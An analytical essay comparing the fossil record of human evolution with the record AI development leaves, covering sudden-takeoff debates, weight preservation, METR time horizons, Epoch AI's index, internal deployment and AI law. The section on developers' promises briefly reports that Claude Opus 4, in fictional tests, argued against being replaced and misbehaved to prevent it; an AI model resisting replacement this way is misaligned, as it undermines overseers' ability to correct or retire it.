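Extinct toolmakers are a better test of this idea than chimpanzees. *H. erectus* made hand axes for more than a million years and presumably depended on them, so selection had a long time to favour individuals who learned to make them well. Yet stoneworking hardly became more complicated before 600,000 years ago. If simple changes could have produced much better toolmakers, the delay is hard to explain. Better tools may have brought little extra food, or the improvements may have been in wood and fibre that have since rotted. Still, the record gives Christiano's idea less support than a comparison with chimpanzees alone would suggest.

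Ngo thinks Christiano's argument needs two things to be true. There must be simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he considers about 50% likely. And AI developers must consistently pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more useful, which he considers about 30% likely. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is about 15%. He doubts the second partly because AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

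Ngo offers three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. Selection may never have favoured it directly (45%), it may be of little use without other mental and social skills (40%), or it may be too complex to evolve without them (15%). In support of the second, he cites work by Lewis and Laland that agrees with the model of accumulating techniques. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the number of learners it passes through on average. Intermediate species that differed only slightly in their ability to imitate could therefore have had very different amounts of culture, and if they were still alive, we would see technology rise steeply from one species to the next while skill rose gently.

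The disagreement depends on why the discontinuity arose. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)…?*, a comment on the debate, asks whether evolution took an odd route through the possible minds or whether usefulness rises abruptly among possible minds whatever the route. If the odd route explains the discontinuity, about 100,000 years of moderate selection should be enough to give chimpanzees the beginnings of culture. If the abruptness is general, AI developers could encounter it too, however carefully they aim at usefulness. If other hominins had survived, they would help to answer this, because evolution would have reached them by several routes. If all of them had become much more capable at about the same level of skill, the second explanation would be considerably stronger.

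In a reply to Christiano that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky argues that brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans proved general enough to build nuclear plants. Selection for practical skills can therefore produce abilities that go far beyond them. But *H. erectus* made the first hand axes and then had over a million years to invent something more. Either their brains were not yet general enough, or they were and later inventions had to wait for knowledge to accumulate. Raising an *H. erectus* child in a human family would show which explanation is right. Without that test, the hand axes are consistent with both.

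### Longer childhoods and accumulated culture

In his interview with Patel, Shulman explains how intelligence could have grown through a self-reinforcing process. A small mammal with a 50% chance of dying every three months has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving for 30 months, so it would almost certainly die during a childhood that long. Hominins were large, long-lived animals with relatives who could teach them, so they gained more from a bigger brain and a longer childhood to learn in. The skills they learned brought in the food to support both.

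He thinks the great change came when hominins began to gain techniques faster than they lost them. Chimpanzees and other primates copy useful tricks but easily forget them. Even *H. sapiens* can lose techniques, as the isolated people of Tasmania did with some of their fishing methods. If he is right, the extinct species were partway through this change, and their brains, childhoods and technologies should fall between those of apes and ours. The evidence is mixed. *H. erectus* had a much larger brain than an ape, but its brain apparently grew at a rapid, chimpanzee-like rate in childhood.

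Shulman sees no reason for the limits that held animals back to apply to AI. Each extension of an animal's childhood multiplies the risk that it will die, for example to a predator, before it can use what it learned, whereas doubling the length of an AI training run roughly doubles its cost. This is an argument for continued improvement in AI, and it would be no weaker if the intermediate species between apes and humans had survived, because it implies a gradual series of larger brains and longer childhoods.

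If accumulated knowledge accounts for most of the gap between apes and humans, a larger AI brain would not necessarily produce a similar jump. Vinding builds on this by arguing that the gap reflects a change from zero to one, in which humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having an advanced language and a great deal of technology. Later improvements may be large, but they cannot repeat that first change from none to some. He places these leaps mainly between early and present-day humans, and attributes them to culture as much as to biology.

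Extinction has made the human achievement look more like a single event to Vinding, who doubts a sudden takeoff, as well as to those who expect one. He writes that only humans build on their ancestors' inventions, which is true of the species now alive. But the tar Neanderthals made suggests that they may have done so too. If they were still alive, the change would look more like a series of partial steps than a jump from zero to one. Vinding's point about timing holds up better, since farming and science arose within *H. sapiens*.

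Yudkowsky takes the possibility of one-time gains seriously. He accepts that speech and writing changed how knowledge accumulates, and that individual brains don't deserve all the credit for the results. But he doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained nearly everything there is to gain from sharing knowledge. Humans still have to teach each new person from the beginning, while AI systems might copy a complete skill from one to another. He also asks why printing seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing if the decisive threshold had already been crossed.

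Hominins made other one-time gains before symbolic language. They could make the first hand axe and light the first fire only once, and other such gains followed. Symbolic language may not be the last one either, so the fact that humans cannot repeat it is a weak reason to expect AI to produce nothing comparable.

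## What record AI development leaves of its earlier stages

A living *H. erectus* would settle several disputes about the ape–human gap, but nobody will ever have one to test. AI researchers can still test some earlier language models. Anyone can download GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and give it a test written today.

They can do so because a trained model consists almost entirely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who keeps the weights and a program to run them keeps the model's abilities, whereas a skull preserves only the outline of a brain.

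| Question | Extinct hominin | Superseded model whose weights survive |
|---|---|---|
| How large was it? | Braincase volume, if there is a skull | Exact number of parameters |
| What could it do? | Artefacts show a minimum | Researchers can run it on any test |
| How did it work inside? | Outer shape of the brain only | Every parameter is readable, though hard to interpret |
| When did it exist? | Often uncertain by tens of thousands of years | Release date, to the day |
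| How did it develop? | A few skeletons of children | Copies from during training, if anyone saved them |
| What did it descend from? | Bone shape and sometimes DNA | Developer's records, often secret |
| Could it have learned more? | Unknown | Researchers can train it further |

Researchers can't raise an *H. erectus* child to test whether the species lacked the brain for algebra or only the teaching, but they routinely run the equivalent experiment on AI models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1-8B, a small model Meta had published six months earlier, on about 800,000 examples written mostly by DeepSeek's own stronger models. Llama then solved 50% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest. GPT-4o, which was far ahead of the original Llama on most tests, solved 9%. The contest has only 30 questions, but a difference that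 large is unlikely to be luck. Llama's ability in this kind of mathematics had been limited more by its training than by its size.

Tests of old models can also mislead, because an old model in a new scaffold may do things that none of its users saw when it was new. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools and manages its work. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, runs each model it tests inside one, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

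### Open weights and checkpoints

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone can keep and run a copy, so the model is hard to lose. Suppose 100 people keep copies and each copy has a 5% chance of lasting fifty years. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy lasts is $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. Real losses are less independent because many people rely on the same few websites, but a single event is unlikely to destroy every private copy.

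Published parameters are normally only those of the finished model. Its earlier stages survive in checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during training, mainly so that they can resume after a crash. Most developers keep checkpoints private, but Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 154 for each of the 16 models they trained for *Pythia*, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The first 11 checkpoints are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step up to 143,000. A model processes about 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, every 1,000 steps.

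Checkpoints can show when a change happened. Biderman and colleagues tested whether the models answered questions better when the terms in the questions were common in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this link appeared only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Someone with only the finished models could have found the link but not when it appeared. The equivalent for hominins would be a skeleton and a set of test scores from each of 154 points in the history of one species.

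A checkpoint from halfway through training can make an early stage look less able than a finished model of that level would have been, because it has missed two later steps. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which improves the result, and then train the model further to follow instructions.

Storing a model costs far less than keeping it running for the public. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-4 would take up about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, if the unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters is right.

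### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include the usefulness of old models for research, some users' attachment to them, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to prevent this. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have interests of their own, so it will interview each model about its development and use when it retires it, and keep the transcript with the weights. For someone reconstructing the history of AI, the weights are much more useful than the interview, because they make it possible to run the model and ask it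 new questions.

Preserving a model does not give outsiders access to it. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and programmers can apply to use it, but the company does not promise the same for other models. The preservation commitment also does not mention checkpoints, and it lasts only as long as the company exists.

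Other developers seem to have promised less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, though this was one close observer's impression and not a survey. Other companies' practices vary. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Publishing weights is a firmer guarantee than promising to keep them, because the developer cannot take the copies back.

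### METR's time horizons

Published test scores are the part of the record that outsiders use most. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is the time a skilled human would need, not the time the model takes. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If a task takes a human a time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, METR estimates the model's chance of success as

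$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7, for example, a model would succeed at about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizons have lengthened fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, while the step between the two models is only about 1.3. The series shows a steep rise, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of this step. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least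 16 hours, the point above which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

The main difficulty is a shortage of tasks that the newest models fail, so choices in the analysis now matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that measuring those capabilities is getting harder.

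The overall pace is much better established than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts lengthened them by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more capable people, an untested possibility that could affect the doubling time.

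Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid progress on METR's chart could partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises. Endocranial volume has a similar weakness, because an extra 100 ml may not bring the same gain in ability at every size.

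### Epoch AI's index

The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and tests on one scale. In outline, a model of capability $C$ on a test of difficulty $D$ gets a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

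where $\alpha$ is specific to the test. A model scores half marks when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The models in a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* are closely spaced. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154.0. Another 74 entries, including some versions of the same model, lie between them, and the widest gap between neighbours is 1.7 points, or 6% of the distance between the two scores. By comparison, the widest gap between species averages for endocranial volume is 29% of the distance from chimpanzees to living humans.

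That comparison makes AI development look slightly more gradual than it was, because many of the models that fill the gaps came out after stronger ones. Among models that set a new record on release, the largest step was 5.9 points, by OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. At the average pace since GPT-4, that advance would have taken about ten months, but it came three months after the previous record. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, o1 was about seven months ahead of the trend. But the intervals for o1 and the previous record holder are so wide that the true step could be anything from about 2 to 13 points.

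The series is detailed enough to show changes of pace, but not to date them exactly. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October of that year. Researchers who study fossil skulls similarly disagree about when the rate of increase in brain size changed, but their estimates differ by hundreds of thousands of years.

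Epoch AI also revises its scores as results come in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed it at 169 in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October 2026. A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies between fields. Lee puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering, where Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

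Scores for older models are often the least certain. The interval for Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, runs from 94 to 125. Its weights are public, so anyone could run it on more tests to get a better estimate, which isn't possible with the scarce *Homo* fossils of 2.5 million years ago.

### How often new models appear

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026).

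Releases came even closer together in the autumn of 2026. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, as Mantell and Stewart report. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had results for Gemini 4 Carbon by 28 October, when only selected users had access. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis counts it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

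Models released close together can still differ widely in score. Carbon scored nine points above Argon on Artificial Analysis's index, which uses a different scale from Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, Argon scored nine points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released only in early September. But other companies already had models that scored between those two, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. One developer's series can therefore jump while the field as a whole moves in smaller steps, just as a record of hominins from one region can miss species that lived elsewhere.

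### Old abilities at lower prices

When a better model replaces an older one, the older level of ability often stays in use because developers soon offer it in a cheaper model. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, scores 127.0 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the original GPT-4. OpenAI charged 15 cents per million input tokens for GPT-4o mini, compared with $30 for GPT-4 at its launch. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

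Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts the typical fall at about 13-fold a year. Some prices fall much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

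A weaker AI model can stay in use if it is cheap, because most users don't need the strongest model for most tasks. Neanderthals depended on the same game as *H. sapiens* and apparently had no similar way to survive alongside them.

A cheap successor preserves an earlier model's level of ability but not the model itself. GPT-6.2 Sol may be better than GPT-6 Astra at some tasks and worse at others, even if their total scores are the same. Its release date is also a misleading guide to when that level was first reached. Anyone who used *H. naledi* to date small brains would be wrong by millions of years, and someone who knew only the models on sale in November 2026 could misdate a level of ability by months.

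### Results that nobody can repeat

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or authorises, and outsiders lose access when the developer withdraws it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing computer code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, objected that nobody would be able to repeat the many published studies that had used Codex. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers, who still needed the company's permission to use it.

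Withdrawals of models have already left gaps in METR's series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, has new measurements for only 14 of the 33 models METR had tested before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The old scores remain, but if someone finds a fault in the old tasks, there may be no way to correct those scores.

Some gaps in METR's record exist because it doesn't have time to test every model. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and about a thousand runs. In the summer of 2026, its page listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It can evaluate a missing model later if the model is still available.

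Faulty software can make the same open weights perform worse, so METR has to find a company that runs an open-weight model correctly and consistently before testing it. A future researcher would need working software as well as the weights.

### What a later observer could reconstruct

How much of AI's development someone could reconstruct in fifty years depends on which records survive. If only the published scores survived, they would show the order in which public models appeared and roughly how fast they improved, to within months. They would show little about abilities that nobody had thought to test in time.

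Open weights would add much more. If every closed model had vanished at the end of 2025, the open-weight models in Epoch AI's table would still form a series from about the level of GPT-4 up to 145.3 points, with no step larger than 3.8 points, and researchers could run all of them on new tests. But the best closed model scored 154.0, so the top 8.7 points would have no surviving example. Open-weight models later reach levels that closed models reached first, with a delay that Mantell and Stewart put at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The most capable models of any given moment would still be missing, along with whatever was peculiar to them.

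Developers' archives could fill most of that gap if the companies preserved them and gave outsiders access. Anthropic has promised only preservation. None of these records would show whether a company had skipped a stage or had never released it.

The path of public AI since about 2019 is therefore far easier to reconstruct than human evolution, at least in outline. But while the earliest hominins left the fewest bones, the AI record is weakest for the newest and strongest models, which are the hardest to measure and the least likely to have public weights. Evidence about those models would matter most in a dispute over whether AI had made a sudden jump.

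## How intermediate AI systems could go unseen

In fifty years, historians may be able to reconstruct most of AI's development from preserved weights and test scores, but a warning is useful only to people who get it while they can still act. A stage of AI can exist, and even be preserved, without anyone outside the company that built it seeing it before the next stage arrives.

Some people also see a model well before others do. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, then its strongest model, on 28 October 2026. Its own staff had presumably been using it for some time by then. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), the first outside users were selected cyber defenders, and Google also entered the model in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing programme. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) dates public access to 10 November.

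The public can miss an intermediate AI system because its developer never releases it, because the next system arrives before anyone has studied this one, or because its test scores don't indicate what will follow.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and its results fell into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried.

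Outside mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't give the model a problem of their own. They were in much the same position as an archaeologist with a hand axe, which shows only the minimum its maker could do. They did know roughly how often the model had failed, which an archaeologist can't learn about a toolmaker from an excavation. But they couldn't tell from the papers how good the model was at anything besides mathematics, or how long it had been this good. If OpenAI had kept the papers to itself, the public would not have known that this stage existed.

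Carbon's restricted release hid much less. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) describes the early users as cybersecurity companies, which could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had it. The general public got access 13 days later, the same delay that followed the partner release of Google's previous model, Argon. In the meantime, people could read Artificial Analysis's scores for Carbon.

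### How long the public waits

Nobody outside the companies has measured the usual delay between a model's first internal use and its release, so the best evidence comes from a few individual cases. In *How useful is the information you get*, the safety researcher Buck estimates that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and that it kept o1 secret for ten months. The ten months are counted from November 2023, when an early version called Q* already existed, so they measure the age of the project more than the age of the finished model.

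Buck thinks these delays have since become much shorter, because companies with close rivals now release models soon after training and testing them. When Buck wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release Claude Mythos, but it had published test results about a month after it began using the model internally.

A model must exist by the time outside testers receive it, so the date they received it puts a lower limit on the delay. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects such dates from company documents. An AI model did most of the research for it and the compiler only spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong.

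| Model | First dated outside access | Release | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

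The true delay can be far longer than the minimum. For o1-preview the minimum is nine days, though the project behind it was at least ten months old. My guess of one to three months would fit what we know about recent models. The starting point is also vague, because staff often use a model before it is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos was widely used inside the company during the later stages of its development.

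### Whether commercial pressure exposes most stages

A company that hides a finished model has paid to build it but isn't earning money by selling it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and financial pressure to release came up in ten of them. One startup founder argued that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it, so "holding a model back is expensive". Other interviewees expected staff to leak milestones, or companies to boast about them. OpenAI's mathematics papers fit the prediction about boasting, because they drew attention to a model the company wasn't yet selling.

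The short delays of the past two years support this argument. But most of the researchers did not expect it to hold for a model that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such a model internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The sample is small, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, but their reasons are worth taking seriously. Twelve of the 25 thought that a release would help competitors. Ten pointed to limited computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to speed up its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, the company would do better to use the computing for its own research than to rent it to customers for much less than $1 million.

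A company can also earn money from a model without releasing it. One interviewee expected developers to train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller models trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Customers would then see only the smaller models. Buck adds that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants, in which it is hard to tell what the underlying model is doing.

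The main weakness of the commercial argument is that it depends on close competition. Buck expects a company to feel less need to release anything if it is confident of a solid lead, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its research. Commercial pressure should therefore expose most stages while several companies are level, but fewer if one company pulls far ahead, which is the scenario that worries people who expect a sudden takeoff.

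*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models concentrates power and makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it. Early release has drawbacks too, which is evidently why Google gave Carbon to defenders first. But a company can publish a model's test results without giving anyone access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### What the law requires

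California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally.

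A large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and so does the Illinois law.

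| Rules | In force from | What officials receive about internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Confidential risk summaries every three months | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Risk summaries, normally every three months, and a yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours |
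| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures | As little as 2 days |

All three states set a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois audit is the main addition to the California model. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. That should make the summaries more trustworthy, though an audit of procedures may not reveal how capable an internal model is.

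The EU's AI Act may not cover internal models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question and examines several arguments on each side. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. That wording seems to cover a model a company uses in its European offices, but it fits less well if the company uses the model only in California. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think this exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model.

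Even if the Act applies, its Code of Practice requires detailed model reports only for models that a company puts on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators would see a company's policies and any serious incidents, but not what its internal models can do.

The American summaries have a similar gap. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. An internal model that made a large advance in mathematics would not have to appear in a summary unless the company had assessed it for a risk of that kind. Kwon and Casper add that officials receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check the summaries. The company also decides when a model counts as substantially modified, which is difficult to judge if it retrains the model a little every day.

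Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after every major update, and at least every 90 days. They also want to know how each internal model is related to the public ones, how much computing it uses, and how long it works without human direction. They accept that some of this information would help competitors or lead them to speed up, so they suggest giving sensitive details to regulators first and publishing them later.

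### Five steps in ten weeks

Even if companies released every model immediately, the stages might pass too quickly for anyone to study them. Suppose AI improves in five equal steps, each with its own model, and a thorough evaluation takes four weeks. Four weeks is 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

| | Four months per step | Two weeks per step |
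|---|---|---|
| Time for all five steps | 20 months | 10 weeks |
| Time left when an evaluation ends | About 13 weeks | None; the next model came out two weeks earlier |
| Models one team can evaluate before the fifth is out of date | 5 | 2 |
| Steps hidden by a two-month release delay | Half a step | About 4 |

A single team that takes the models in order falls further and further behind. If an evaluation takes $T$ weeks and a new model appears every $d$ weeks, with $T$ greater than $d$, the results for model number $n$ arrive

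$$T+(n-1)(T-d)$$

weeks after its release. For the fifth model this comes to 12 weeks, by which time the whole series has been out of date for 10. More teams would remove the queue, but each result would still describe a model that two others had followed.

The last row of the table concerns models the public hasn't seen. A two-month delay makes little difference when a step takes four months. If a step took two weeks, the same delay would put the company on its fifth model when the public got the first. Official reports would have the same problem, because about six steps would fit between quarterly summaries.

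Evaluators have already had to work faster than the EU's guideline recommends. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days and its American counterpart had a week. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. AI agents might speed up evaluations as well as development, but it still takes months to find out what happens when millions of people use a model.

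### Whether the steps are getting shorter

New models appear more often than before. *The Release Clock* (2026) calculates that the major AI companies together released a leading model every 38 days in 2023, 29 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 and 8 days in 2026. But these figures count all releases equally, however large or small the improvement. If a company splits one large improvement into four small releases, the count quadruples but progress is no faster. Frequent small releases do make the intermediate stages easier to see, if someone has time to test them.

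Measured progress has sped up by much less than in the example, where the steps became nearly nine times as fast. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration on its index in 2024, which would shorten a four-month step to about two months. METR's 40% acceleration would shorten it to just under three months. Evaluators could keep up with either pace.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

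But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is the process in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International reported his comments in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two accounts can both be true. AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep the pace steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Something may also have changed between the two accounts, when the company released two more models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the index is internal.

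The evidence so far therefore shows that progress has accelerated moderately, but is nowhere near five steps in ten weeks. Steps that short would probably require AI to do most of the research on its successors, which is also when companies would have the strongest reasons to keep their models private.

### Scores that give no warning

People can test a model at length and still not foresee what the next one will do. This was the subject of a dispute in 2022 and 2023 about "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues used that term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extending the trend from the smaller models. In one test of simple arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. This looked like the kind of threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares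 see in human evolution.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the marking was responsible for most of these jumps. Many tests gave credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer consists of $L$ tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

$$p^L$$

If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, raising the chance $p$ of getting each one right from 50% to 80% lifts the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it from 80% to 99% lifts the score to 90%. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been getting steadily better at each token. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared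 under two scoring methods, one of which was all-or-nothing.

All-or-nothing marking caused many of the jumps in AI test scores, but such jumps can still matter. A computer program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its users get an all-or-nothing result too. Tests that give partial credit can show that an AI system is getting close to writing programs that work, if somebody runs those tests.

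Later work found that not all the jumps come from marking. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, regardless of size. On several tests, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother ways of marking. Schaeffer and others also found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one, and those probabilities can change in different ways as models grow.

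Some forecasts have worked. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller size. In some cases they could then predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. But Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reviewed earlier results and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 39% of tasks.

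These studies used models far weaker than today's, and all the methods require someone to think of the right test beforehand. Developers can use these methods more easily than the public can, because they have the small models, the checkpoints and the probabilities behind each answer, while outsiders often get only a final score. Still, Buck recalls that the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it.
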